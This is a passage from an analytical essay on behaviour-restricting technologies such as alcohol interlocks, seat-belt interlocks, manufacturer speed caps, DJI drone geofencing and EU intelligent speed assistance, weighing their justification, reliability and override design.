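Brownsword's objection is stronger when applied to a whole society than to one device. If cars, phones, doors and payment systems all prevented wrongdoing, people might get little practice in restraining themselves. Smids replies that accepting speed assistance does not commit anyone to accepting other behaviour-regulating technologies. Logically he is right, because each needs its own justification. Rich's worry is political. He warns that once the public is comfortable with one successful device, it may examine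 the next less carefully. Brownsword himself has looked for safeguards short of rejecting the technology. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, he considers what conditions a moral community might want to place on its use.

Punishment also teaches people what society considers wrong, and that lesson may fade if a device prevents an offence and fewer trials take place. But people may also come to see an act as wrong when hardly anybody does it. Rich describes both possibilities and doesn't say which is likelier. He thinks the loss would be modest for drunk driving, because the courts would still punish people who got around the device or drove under the influence of other drugs.

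### Restraint without a court

In the United States, a judge or an official can already require a convicted drunk driver to fit an alcohol interlock, which prevents the engine from starting until the driver gives a clean breath sample. The conviction justifies the restriction. A government that required the device in every new car would be restricting millions of people with no such conviction, and Rich argues that it would need a different justification.

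Rich's main example is a system that the US government and carmakers were developing when he wrote. It would measure alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin, without a tube to blow into. Rich assumed that it would be accurate to 0.0003 grams per decilitre near the American legal limit of 0.08. Its designers would still have to decide who should bear the remaining errors. If they set the cut-off at 0.0797, measurement errors would let no drunk driver through, but the system would stop a few people just under the limit. Rich favours a setting of this kind. It reverses the old legal maxim that it is better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. He defends the reversal because the innocent driver loses a journey but is not punished. A driver just below the limit is also somewhat more dangerous than a sober one.

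Malfunctions are harder to excuse, because they can strand someone who has drunk nothing. If an alcohol detector wrongly blocked one sober journey in 10,000, it would block about 10,000 journeys a day in a country where people make 100 million car journeys daily. Some of those drivers would be on their way to work or to a doctor.

Under American constitutional law, the government may not take away a person's driving licence without due process. To decide what process is due, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to suspend licences before holding a hearing. Rich infers that a court would probably let an alcohol detector block a car without a prior hearing, since the driver would be stopped only until the error passed or the device was repaired, and a hearing before every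 blocked journey would make the device useless. But he thinks drivers may be entitled to a hearing afterwards, and that the detector should keep a record so they can prove what happened. That record creates another problem, because it shows when someone drank and tried to drive, and insurers and advertisers would like to have it.

The lack of a court matters most where an error could do irreversible harm. A later hearing can compensate someone for a missed day's work, but it is little help to someone who needed to reach hospital.

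### Protecting operators from themselves

The argument from harm to others does not apply to every safeguard. A seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it. Rich describes the offence of driving without a belt as a classic case of paternalism, in which the state restricts people for their own good, even though unbelted passengers can injure others in the car and the public often pays for medical care. He leaves open how much extra justification paternalism needs.

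A speed limiter takes away a driver's option to endanger others, who could reasonably object to her having it. When a device makes her wear a seat belt, she is both the person objecting and the one with the most to gain, so her consent matters more. If she chose the device herself, as a driver may choose a stricter setting on a speed limiter, it serves her own plan and hardly overrules her. If the state imposed it, the state has to show either that she is mistaken about her own interests or that the benefit is large enough to outweigh her objection. Overruling a gambler on his way to the casino or an injured passenger who wants to go home is harder to justify, because it interferes with the person's larger plans, while buckling a belt only takes a few seconds.

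In the 1970s the United States tried a seat-belt interlock, which prevented a car's engine from starting until the driver and any front-seat passengers had fastened their belts. Belt use at the time was only 11 to 14 per cent, according to a Marist Poll account of attitudes to seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, wanted cars to protect people without any action on their part, through airbags or automatic belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts that NHTSA turned to the interlock as an interim measure when it became clear that these would be late. The rule took effect on 15 August 1973 and covered cars of the 1974 model year.

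The interlock did raise belt use, since people in the 1974 cars that had one wore belts more than people in cars with a reminder or with nothing. They also resented it, and some accused the government of "Big Brotherism". A 1974 press report, quoted in the blog post *Ah, Yes, I Remember It Well* (2022), describes members of Congress as impressed by the volume and vehemence of the letters they received, and gives the House vote to end the requirement as 339 to 49. The resulting law forbade NHTSA to require interlocks, and owners could disable the ones they had. According to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars Less Safe*, the same act gave Congress 60 days to veto any federal standard calling for airbags or similar equipment.

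Three decades after the 1974 law passed, the National Academies reported that it still prevented NHTSA from requiring technologies such as seat-belt reminders. Belt use in the United States was then 75 per cent, compared with 90 to 95 per cent in Canada, Australia and several northern European countries. A regulator that imposes a strong safeguard before the public will accept it may therefore lose the power to impose weaker ones.

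The episode also suggests that people reject safeguards that interfere with common habits. The interlock interfered with something more than four in five Americans did whenever they got into a car. An alcohol detector that worked well and needed no breath tube would affect far fewer people. Rich cites a 2007 survey in which only 2.2 per cent of drivers on weekend nights were over the limit. Speeding is much more common, so a fixed speed limiter might meet the same resistance as the interlock, even though its purpose is to protect other people.

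None of this shows that the interlock was unjustified. Voters can reject a measure that would have done them good, and the people the interlock saved had no way of knowing to write in its favour. The vote may also have reflected more than public opinion. Mother Jones (1977), a magazine sharply critical of the car industry, attributed the amendment's success partly to industry lobbying and reported that some congressional staff claimed Ford had written it. The rise in belt use does not prove that the interlock was justified either, since an effective device can still be too intrusive. The interlock mainly benefited the person it constrained, so an objection that succeeds against it may fail against a device that protects pedestrians.

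### A test for regulators

A regulator who is considering a fixed limit could ask six questions:

1. **Severity and victims.** How serious is the harm, and does it fall on other people or mainly on the operator?
2. **Clarity of the rule.** Can a machine apply the rule by measuring something, or does the rule depend on intentions and circumstances?
3. **Legitimate exceptions.** How often do people have a good reason to break the rule, and what happens if they can't?
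4. **Reliability of detection.** How often will the device block lawful conduct, and how often will it miss a violation?
5. **Milder means.** Would a warning, a fine or a limit with an override achieve most of the benefit?
6. **Appeal.** Can a person whom the device has wrongly stopped get moving again quickly, and have the error corrected and compensated afterwards?

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. If the harm is slight, no fixed limit is justified, however well the device works. If the harm is serious but exceptions are common, detection is poor or appeals come too late, the regulator should usually keep the safeguard but let the operator override it.

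A fixed limit is easy to justify when a court orders an alcohol interlock for someone with two convictions for drunk driving. The harm is severe and falls largely on others. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths. The limit is a number that a machine can measure. Exceptions are rare, and the driver knows about the device in advance, so he can arrange for someone else to drive in an emergency. The interlock will sometimes make mistakes, but they fall on a person whose own conduct led to the order. His two convictions show that the threat of punishment did not deter him. He had a hearing before the restraint began, and he can go back to the court if the device is faulty. Rich notes that such interlocks have reduced reoffending.

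Putting a detector in every car would barely change the first three answers. It would change the fourth and sixth, because the detector's errors would fall mostly on sober people who had never appeared before a court.

A fixed speed limiter in every private car is a hard case. The harm from speeding is again severe, and much of it falls on people outside the car. Trials of speed assistance suggest that a limiter would prevent a good part of it. Smids's argument is strongest on this first question.

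A car may perceive a different speed limit from the one that applies, even though the limit itself is a clear number. If the car misses a 30 km/h sign, the limiter protects nobody, and if it reads 50 on a motorway where the limit is 130, traffic from behind may endanger its occupants. Unlike an alcohol detector, which measures the driver directly, a speed limiter depends on signs and maps that other people have to maintain.

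Legitimate reasons to exceed the speed limit are rare as a share of all journeys, and a regulator can exempt police cars and ambulances. The remaining cases include emergency drives to hospital, when a passenger could die because the car was held to the limit. Phoning an official to have the limiter released might take too long for a bleeding passenger, and an appeal hearing a month later would only establish what had gone wrong.

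Cameras and fines have not stopped speeding, but a milder kind of limiter is available, which the driver can override by pressing the accelerator harder. EU rules already permit it. It restrains people who speed from inattention or habit, but still lets a driver speed up at once when the limiter misreads a sign or an injured passenger needs to get to hospital. A regulator could therefore require an overridable limiter now, but would need far more reliable information about speed limits and a workable provision for emergencies before removing the override. Keeping the override in the meantime would leave pedestrians at greater risk. If most drivers who use it turn out to be merely late, the case for making it harder to use becomes much stronger.

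## Judging manufacturers' limits that are stricter than the law

A manufacturer can build a limit into its product that no law requires. Rich's objections to perfect prevention do not apply directly to such limits, because he defines impossibility structures as the work of governments. A carmaker can decide what to sell but cannot forbid anyone to drive fast.

People rarely question a manufacturer's freedom to sell a product that does less than the law allows. A small car with a weak engine may be unable to exceed 180 km/h, and people don't accuse its maker of restricting the driver. A software speed cap is more contentious because the car could go faster, so the buyer has paid for power that the maker withholds. The maker may also be able to change the cap after the sale.

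Whether a manufacturer's speed cap is stricter than the law depends on where the car is. On an unrestricted stretch of German autobahn, a cap of 180 km/h prevents the driver from reaching speeds that are legal there. On a French motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, the same cap blocks only speeds that are already illegal, and the driver can still exceed the limit by up to 50 km/h.

### Speed caps on cars

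The best-known cap dates from 1987, when BMW limited its new twelve-cylinder saloon, the 750i, to 250 km/h. According to European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters*, BMW wanted to defuse German politicians' efforts to impose an autobahn speed limit. Just Auto's *Car makers dropping 250km/h speed limit* recounts that Mercedes, Audi and others adopted the cap, but Porsche did not.

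The cap was never very firm. Klugescheid, a BMW executive, told the Australian motoring site WhichCar that it was a gentlemen's agreement and that owners could have it removed. BMW sells an optional package that raises the top speed of its M5 and M2 models, and independent tuners remove the cap for a few hundred dollars, according to Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed*. Audi, BMW and Lexus later began exploring higher limits because some customers wanted cars that could reach 300 km/h and such cars had high profit margins.

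Klugescheid also agreed that the cap was one of the main reasons the German government had not regulated cars' performance. As a BMW executive he is not a neutral witness, but carmakers elsewhere seem to have reasoned similarly. In 1989 Japanese manufacturers agreed to limit their engines to 276 horsepower, and they kept to the agreement for about 15 years. Jalopnik interprets both agreements as attempts to pre-empt government intervention.

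In March 2019 Volvo Cars announced that it would limit all its cars to 180 km/h from 2020, as part of its aim that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in a new Volvo. It argued that above certain speeds, safety technology and road design can no longer prevent severe injuries. The cap significantly reduced the top speed of some models. For example, *Volvo gives itself a speed limit* (Taylor, 2019) lists the claimed top speed of the XC90, a large Volvo, as 212 km/h.

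By May 2020 every new Volvo was capped at 180 kph. Volvo Cars' *Every Volvo model now comes with a 180kph speed limit* (2020) acknowledges that some observers had questioned carmakers' right to impose such limits, and says the company was willing to lose customers over the issue.

Volvo's 180 km/h cap probably prevents few deaths. IEEE Spectrum's *Volvo Sets a Top Speed for All its Cars* points out that it mainly affects autobahn drivers and people who are already breaking the law. Volvo cited a finding that speeding caused 25 per cent of American road deaths in 2017, but that figure includes drivers at much lower speeds, whom the cap does not affect. Mandatory speed assistance is better suited to those drivers because it responds to the limit on each road. Volvo called the cap a signal about the dangers of speeding and conceded that it was not a cure-all.

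On 26 April 2021 Renault's chief executive, Luca de Meo, announced a 180 km/h cap for new Renault and Dacia models from 2022. He blamed excessive speed for a third of fatal accidents, according to Stopford's *Renault limiting its cars' top speed to 180km/h*. Euronews' *Some drivers fume at Renault's plan to limit top speed* (2021) reported that the European Transport Safety Council welcomed the plan, while some French social media users predicted it would put off foreign buyers. Renault exempted Alpine, its performance brand, according to Firstpost's *All new Renault and Dacia models to have a limited top speed* (2021).

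### Limits set by the owner

Volvo also gave each new car a Care Key, which lets the owner set a lower top speed before lending the car to a relative or an inexperienced driver. Ford's MyKey lets an owner program a key with restrictions for another driver, typically a teenager.

An owner has a stronger claim than a manufacturer to restrict a driver in this way. A mother who could refuse to lend her son her car may instead lend it on the condition that he stays below 110 km/h. She knows how well he drives, and he can ask her to change the setting. Volvo chose one limit for all its customers without knowing how well each of them drives.

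But owning the car does not entitle her to endanger the borrower. If she sets the limit at 70 and he has to join a fast motorway, he may be unable to keep up with traffic. He also cannot reset the key if a friend in the car needs a hospital. The manufacturer therefore shares responsibility for how owners use the feature. It could block dangerously low settings and make sure the borrower sees the limit before setting off.

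The borrower's freedom to decline the vehicle also varies. A teenager can usually take the bus, but an employee whose company has capped the speed of its vans may risk his job if he refuses to drive one.

### DJI's no-fly zones

In 2013 DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, introduced *geofencing*, which uses satellite positioning to keep a drone out of areas marked on a map, such as those around airports. DJI enforced this limit for more than a decade and then largely gave it up. Few rules covered small drones in 2013, and Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said that anyone could buy one in a shop and be flying it half an hour later (Hollister, *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*).

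DJI tightened the system after one of its drones crashed in the White House grounds in January 2015. Kedmey (2015) reported in *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* that DJI had announced an update it called mandatory, which would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and create no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports. A later version let pilots override the block in some situations. Schroth (2016) described that version in *DJI releases public beta of GEO*, when it was in public testing.

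In the no-fly zones, pilots had to apply to DJI for an unlocking licence and wait for an employee to review the application, even if they already had permission from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a guide for emergency services, includes a template letter that agencies can copy onto their letterhead.

On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would display the FAA's data and the former no-fly zones would become "enhanced warning zones", which pilots can enter after dismissing an alert. The company had begun similar changes in the UK and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

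DJI said it was following the principle that operators are responsible for where they fly. No regulator had made geofencing compulsory since 2013. Regulators had instead required training, permission to fly near airports, and Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight. In a second post, DJI added that its zones had not always matched the FAA's and that this had confused pilots.

The company also objected to the delays that double approval caused. Welsh estimated that about half of American urban areas lie in controlled airspace. A surveyor inspecting a roof there might have FAA permission for a fixed period and lose the job while waiting for DJI to unlock the drone. Firefighters and police officers helping in a neighbouring district sometimes lost minutes or hours. When Hollister asked whether anyone had died or been hurt as a result, DJI's representatives could not point to a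 documented case, though they thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances.

An FAA spokesman confirmed that the agency does not require geofencing, according to The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*. Brendan Schulman, Welsh's predecessor at DJI, was more critical. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, and worried most about pilots who know little about restricted airspace.

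Other critics doubted that Remote ID could fill the gap. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* warns that some versions of the technology have technical limits and that owners of older drones may not comply. American rules also exempt drones weighing less than 250 grams. Even when Remote ID works, it helps police find a pilot but does not keep the drone away from a runway.

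DJI said it had seen no evidence that its European changes increased risk. But The Verge reported that the company had kept mandatory no-fly zones around UK airports, so British experience is weak evidence of what happens when a manufacturer removes such zones from American airports.

The timing made some people suspicious. Ten days before the announcement, the US Department of Commerce had taken a step towards banning DJI's drones, and on 8 January a DJI drone had hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles fires. DJI denied any political motive and said it had planned the change months earlier. The collision is weak evidence for either side. Moore notes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that it happened while the old system was still in force, and that the aircraft appears to have been outside the official restricted areas that day.

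The operator was legally responsible for complying both before and after the change. Under the old system, if a pilot forgot to check the airspace, the drone often would not fly. Now she gets a warning if her app is up to date, but the software does not stop her from flying illegally if she dismisses it.

Welsh defended this by comparing a drone to a Cessna, a light aircraft that does not stop its pilot from flying anywhere. The comparison suits a professional drone pilot better than a beginner. A Cessna pilot has had many hours of instruction, whereas DJI's customers, by Welsh's own account, are in the air within half an hour. Welsh also argued that geofencing could never stop a determined offender, who could wrap the positioning receiver in tin foil. But DJI had introduced the zones mainly to prevent accidental intrusions, so their failure against deliberate ones is not a strong reason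 to remove them.

### The buyer's choice

The simplest defence of manufacturers' limits is that a customer who dislikes one can buy from someone else. This defence works fairly well for Volvo, since a driver who wants to do 220 km/h on the autobahn can choose a faster car. Competition also restrains manufacturers. Welsh thought drivers would abandon a brand that restricted their speed in certain areas or kept them out of places they had permission to enter.

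The defence is weaker for drones. DJI controls an estimated 90 per cent of the worldwide consumer market (Hunterbrook Media, *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*). American buyers may soon have fewer alternatives, because the Federal Communications Commission has stopped approving new foreign-made drones unless a security agency clears them (Thubron, *The FCC just banned foreign-made drones from entering the US*).

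If every manufacturer adopts the same limit, buyers have no real choice, and the limit restricts them much as a law would, although no legislature has voted for it. The Japanese agreement on engine power shows that an industry can maintain such an arrangement for years.

Buyers' choices also leave out the people a limit protects. A pedestrian is safer if a stranger's car is slower, but she has no say in which car the stranger buys. A manufacturer that restricts its cars may lose sales and gain nothing from the injuries it prevents, so it will tend to choose a mild limit or abandon a strict one. This is a reason to legislate when the danger to other people is serious.

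### Expertise and self-interest

Manufacturers often know more than legislators about how people use their products and what goes wrong. Volvo based its speed cap on its own research into how people die in its cars. Manufacturers also have a reason to take known risks seriously, because product liability law may require them to pay compensation when a product injures someone.

That incentive can also make a manufacturer too cautious. The victim of a collision may sue, but a surveyor who lost an afternoon's work because his drone would not take off probably won't. The desire to sell more can have the opposite effect, as it did when German carmakers reconsidered the 250 km/h cap.

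Paid exemptions need particular scrutiny. A company that defends a cap on safety grounds should be able to explain why customers who pay extra may exceed it. Taylor mentions that carmakers often raise the German limit for cars with better tyres, which is at least a relevant difference, unlike a fee for changing a line of software.

Removing a limit can also benefit the manufacturer. DJI's staff had to review every unlocking request, and Welsh said that this burden had been growing "exponentially". He denied that saving money had been a focus of the decision. But a company that funds a safeguard voluntarily can drop it when the cost becomes inconvenient, even if the danger remains.

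### Acting before the law or in place of it

A manufacturer's limit can take effect while a legislature is still deciding what to do. DJI introduced its first no-fly zones when regulators had barely begun to deal with consumer drones. Even an incomplete map was useful because it could keep a beginner's drone away from a major airport.

When manufacturers act quickly, they can also remove the pressure to legislate. BMW adopted its 250 km/h cap partly to avoid an autobahn speed limit, which would have protected people from drivers going much slower than that. In the United States, a bill to require geofencing had stalled by late 2015, and Leswing (2015) suggested that this might not matter because the industry seemed ready to deal with the problem itself. Ten years later, DJI withdrew its geofencing zones, and no law required it to replace them.

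Hollister asked Welsh whether regulators had held back because most drones already had DJI's geofencing. Welsh answered that this would be a bad reason, since a French or American drone near an airport is as dangerous as a Chinese one. He was right about what regulators should do, but he didn't say whether this had been their reason.

American legislators returned to the subject in August 2025. A proposal printed in the Congressional Record (2025) would require civil drones to have technology that automatically keeps them out of the areas around certain restricted sites, with regular updates of military boundaries. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Self, 2025), a House proposal, would require geofencing only for DJI's drones. Welsh's point about French and American drones counts against Self's amendment.

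Legislation of this kind goes through public debate and a vote, and affected people can challenge it in court. DJI's customers had no part in drawing its zones and could ask only DJI for an exception. Adam Bry, who runs the American drone maker Skydio, argues more broadly in The Verge's *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines* that technology companies should not decide what uses of drones are acceptable. A similar dispute exists over the usage limits developers place on AI models.

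Bry's position goes too far if it means that a company must sell whatever the law has not yet forbidden. Volvo's customers had no right to a car that could do 212 km/h. A company's decision needs more justification when customers depend on its product and cannot easily switch to another.

### Conditions for a legitimate private limit

The buyer's consent can justify a private limit only if the buyer knew about it, so the manufacturer should disclose it before the sale. For a speed cap, a figure in the specifications is probably enough. BMW Group Classic's *BMW 750i (E32)*, for instance, lists a top speed of 250 km/h. A drone maker would need to show customers where its products will not fly and explain whether it can change those areas later. Second-hand buyers need the same information.

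The manufacturer should also state a safety reason, so that outsiders can check whether the limit fits it. Volvo did this, although critics could fairly say that the expected benefit was small. Renault's reason is harder to reconcile with its exception for Alpine, because excessive speed is as dangerous in an Alpine as in a Dacia. A small benefit may be enough to justify a limit that barely restricts buyers, such as a 180 km/h cap in most countries, but a limit that regularly interferes with lawful work needs better evidence.

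Some limits also need an exception procedure. Volvo can reasonably do without one for its 180 km/h limit, because even a driver with a badly injured passenger has little use for a higher speed. DJI's zones did need one because they blocked legitimate flights every week, but its procedure was too slow for a police officer searching for a missing child. The procedure also let a private company delay a flight that the public regulator had already approved. DJI could instead have made its zones open automatically for any pilot with FAA permission, if its system could be connected to the FAA's.

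DJI could have given emergency services permission in advance. It tried something similar with a programme for qualified organisations, but pilots still had trouble when they moved to another area or changed their login. A better version would have attached the permission to the agency, so that it applied wherever the agency's pilots were working. When a company has most of the market, someone outside it should also hear complaints about refusals.

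Finally, a manufacturer should not tighten a limit without notice. Volvo applied its cap to new cars, so existing owners kept the speed they had paid for. DJI's 2015 update affected drones that people already owned, and the company announced it only days ahead. An urgent danger may justify short notice, but the manufacturer should still tell owners what will change and why. If the update removes a use that the seller advertised, owners should be able to decline it or get their money back.

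When a manufacturer loosens a limit, the people who lose protection are mostly not the owners. DJI talked informally with the FAA before loosening its geofencing in the United States, but it announced the change on the day it took effect. Several months' public notice would have given the FAA and Congress time to decide whether to require geofencing.

Since January 2026, DJI's drones with European class labels have relied only on zones published by national aviation authorities, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*. In Europe, the authorities now decide where drones may fly, DJI displays the zones, and pilots have to comply. If warnings prove too weak, a legislature could require drones to enforce the same zones, and pilots could then take complaints about a zone to the authority that set it.

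## Choosing how strongly speed assistance should intervene

Intelligent speed assistance can respond when a driver is doing 70 km/h on a 50 km/h road, whereas a permanent cap of 180 km/h has no effect there. Versions that intervene more strongly should prevent more speeding, but they also cause more trouble when the car has the wrong speed limit.

### How the car finds the limit

Speed assistance usually combines a camera that recognises signs with an electronic map that stores a limit for each stretch of road. The car uses satellite positioning to work out which stretch it is on. The camera can pick up a temporary sign at roadworks that no map includes, and the map can supply the limit on a country road where the national default applies and no sign shows a number.

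Under the European Commission's technical rules, the car must recognise a numerical sign within two seconds of passing it, or 50 metres at 90 km/h. The requirement applies only if the sign is undamaged, uncovered and in clear view for at least a second, without fog, heavy rain, snow or blinding sunlight. The system may also ignore circumstances that change the national limit, such as a trailer, the weather or the time of day, so a driver towing a caravan may see a limit that is too high for her. If the car can't determine the limit, it must tell the driver, and it must put a question mark beside any figure it assumes.

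To be approved, a system must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80 per cent of the distance on each type of road (urban, non-urban, and motorways or similar). The manufacturer must maintain this reliability for 14 years after building the car. It must offer map updates at least once a year but may charge for them after the first seven years, so the system in an older car could be using out-of-date limits if the owner doesn't pay.

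### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) made speed assistance compulsory for new types of vehicle from 6 July 2022 and for all new vehicles from 7 July 2024. It covers cars, vans, buses and lorries. Article 6 sets the minimum requirements:

- The system must be able to make the driver aware, through the accelerator or some other effective feedback, that she is over the limit.
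- The driver must be able to switch it off.
- It must return to normal operation each time she starts the vehicle.
- It must not affect her ability to exceed the speed it prompts.

The last requirement rules out a fixed limit. Speed assistance is also easier to switch off than automatic emergency braking, which drivers can switch off only through a sequence of actions. The European Transport Safety Council requested a similar sequence for speed assistance, but the Commission's detailed rules do not include one.

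Manufacturers can choose among four responses.

| Response | When it starts | When it stops if the driver keeps speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light and a sound | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 seconds | Sound stops after 5 seconds at most |
| Flashing light and a vibrating or stiffer pedal | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 seconds | Pedal returns to normal after 12 seconds at most |
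| Stiffer pedal alone | Within 1.5 seconds | After 20 seconds at most |
| Speed control | Within 1.5 seconds | When the driver overrides it or switches it off |

The first two start sooner the further the driver is above the limit. Suppose she is holding 70 km/h on the 50 km/h road in a car that uses sound. The sound begins after three seconds and stops within five more. The light flashes for a few seconds longer. After that, she can keep driving at 70 without another warning unless certain events occur, for example if she drops below the limit and exceeds it again, or enters a road with a lower limit. The Commission capped the length of the warnings to reduce annoyance.

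Speed control cuts engine power so that the vehicle settles at the limit or up to 5 km/h below it. Cars and vans may also use their brakes. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder. The override lasts until she slows to the limit, takes her foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds or enters a zone with a lower limit. If she overrides the system on the 50 km/h road and then enters a 30 km/h zone, she has to override it again.

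The same law therefore allows both a five-second sound and a limiter that resumes whenever the driver returns to the speed limit. A manufacturer that doesn't want to irritate its customers has a reason to choose the sound.

### The British field trials

The most useful evidence on overridable limiters comes from trials in Leeds and Leicestershire. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, analysed 79 drivers who each used one of 20 Skodas fitted with a limiter for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. When on, it reduced the throttle near the speed limit and braked if the car went more than 2 per cent over. Drivers could override it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the pedal to the floor.

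While the limiter was on, the share of distance that drivers covered above the limit fell significantly on roads with limits of 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph. There had been little speeding on 60 mph roads, because the shape of the roads already held drivers back. The fastest driving changed most. On 70 mph roads (about 113 km/h), the speed that only 15 per cent of driving exceeded fell from about 80 mph to about 70, according to a later analysis of the trials cited in *The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2023).

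When the researchers turned the limiter off, speeding returned. Across the four trials, speeding was no lower overall in the last month than in the first. This makes it more likely that the limiter caused the improvement, since drivers who had become more careful would have stayed that way. It also suggests that a few months with a limiter do not teach people to drive more slowly without one.

According to figures cited by Day and colleagues, drivers overrode the limiter 16 per cent of the time on 70 mph roads, 13 per cent on 20 mph roads and between 2 and 8 per cent elsewhere. The 20 mph figure is probably based on little driving, because such roads made up only 4 per cent of the network in the Leeds area and 1 per cent in Leicestershire. It is still worrying, because councils tend to set the lowest limits where there are pedestrians.

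Men overrode the limiter more than women did, and younger drivers more than older ones. Lai and colleagues had also asked the drivers beforehand whether they intended to speed. Drivers who said they did overrode the limiter about as much as the others on 30 mph roads, but more on 70 mph roads. People driving for an employer overrode it less than private motorists in town and more on fast roads. Lai and colleagues concluded that the drivers who most need speed assistance tend to use it least.

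The participants had answered newspaper advertisements or volunteered through their employers, so they were not a cross-section of drivers. They had signed an agreement that covered data collection and knew that someone would see how fast they drove. The researchers turned away anyone who had a conviction for an offence such as drunk driving or had been in more than two accidents in three years. Ordinary owners might override a limiter more often than these volunteers did.

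### Predictions for the three versions

The trials tested only the overridable version, so comparing it with a warning or a fixed limit requires a model. Day and colleagues cite one that Lai and other researchers published in 2012. It predicted that serious road injuries would fall by up to 29 per cent if every vehicle had a limiter, by 12 per cent if drivers could use the limiter at their discretion, and by 3 per cent if the system only gave advice.

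For every 1,000 serious injuries, advice would prevent about 30, a limiter that drivers could override or leave off about 120, and a limiter that everybody had to use up to 290. Moving from advice to the optional limiter would prevent about 90 more injuries, and making its use compulsory would prevent up to 170 more. If these figures are roughly right, more than half of the possible benefit comes from limiting the speed of drivers who would otherwise override the limiter or leave it off.

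The figures are predictions, so they are weaker evidence than the trials. The model's discretionary version also does not exactly match EU law. A limiter that turns back on at every start should do somewhat better than one that drivers have to remember to use, while a car with only a five-second sound is closer to the advisory version.

The gap between the versions makes sense if people speed for different reasons. Day and colleagues distinguish deliberate speeding from errors, such as missing a sign or letting the car pick up speed downhill. A warning can correct an error because it tells the driver something she didn't know. A driver who is late for work usually knows the limit already. A limiter restrains her until she deliberately overrides it, so she can't drift into speeding.

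### Why drivers override

Rowe, Maurice-Smith and Mahmood (2021), in *Understanding intentions to override intelligent speed assistance prior to widespread availability*, surveyed 121 drivers, most of whom had little experience of the technology. Drivers' attitudes to overriding strongly predicted whether they intended to do it. The opinions of other people, such as parents and the emergency services, also helped predict this, but drivers' sense of how much control they had over the matter did not.

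These attitudes came partly from a belief that exceeding the limit was sometimes the responsible way to avoid a crash, and partly from beliefs that driving fast shortened journeys and was enjoyable. A designer who wants fewer overrides has to treat the safety belief separately from the others. It is sometimes correct, and even when it isn't, a driver who thinks a limiter endangers her will probably look for a way to switch it off.

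In the British trials, drivers felt that the limiter made most driving safer but increased their risk when overtaking or in fast traffic. By the end of their four months with the limiter, they were less likely to believe that speeding would get them to their destination sooner, but more likely to believe that it would make them feel good.

Rowe and colleagues measured intentions, and people without a limiter can only guess how they would use one. Day and colleagues interviewed 20 British drivers who already had one. Six kept it on all the time, eleven used it for particular journeys and three never used it. The sample is too small to give reliable proportions, but it suggests that many owners will use a limiter selectively if they can. The study also included 20 drivers without a limiter, and interviewees generally found the technology acceptable as long as they could override it and turn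 it off.

In *ISA in the USA*, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) described one of three systems to each of 1,802 American drivers: a warning, a pedal that pushes back, or a limiter. More than 60 per cent of those told about the warning thought it would be acceptable or said they would keep it on. About half said the same of the pedal and of the limiter, although both descriptions told drivers that they could easily override the system. After Reagan and Cicchino adjusted for other differences between the drivers, the preference for warnings shrank, and drivers were 21 per cent more likely to say they would keep the pedal on than the limiter.

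Only a quarter to a third of drivers would accept an intervention at 1 or 2 mph over the limit, but most would accept one at 10 mph over. A regulator could win support by allowing a 10 mph margin, but on a 30 mph street the limiter would then not act until 40 mph, which would permit much of the speeding that endangers pedestrians. A wide margin would do less harm on motorways, which have no pedestrians and are where the British drivers overrode the limiter most.

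In June 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published a draft method for rating speed assistance, the *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol*. It sets requirements for the settings at ignition, the display and the warning. The institute aims to balance effectiveness against what consumers will accept, so it is starting with the mildest version of speed assistance.

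### How often the car has the wrong limit

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for a total of just over 4,500 miles on a wide variety of roads. It measured the share of the distance over which each car showed the right speed limit, which is the method the EU uses for approval, and the share of changes in the limit that each car got right. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for all three.

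| Car | Right limit, by distance | Right limit, at changes | Wrong limits to expect in 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | About 2 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | 3 or 4 |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | About 5 |

The last column multiplies the error rate by 20 to give the number of wrong limits a driver would see if she passed 20 changes of speed limit on her way to work. She would see about five in the MG, the worst car (20 × 25.7 per cent = 5.1), and about two in the BMW, the best (20 × 9.7 per cent = 1.9).

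Both ways of scoring can be accurate because most mistakes do not last long. Suppose a driver covers 90 km of motorway and 10 km of town, and the car has the wrong limit only for 2 km in town. By distance, it scores 98 per cent overall and 80 per cent in town, so it would pass on those figures. Those 2 km could include several short stretches past schools, each with its own limit that the car missed.

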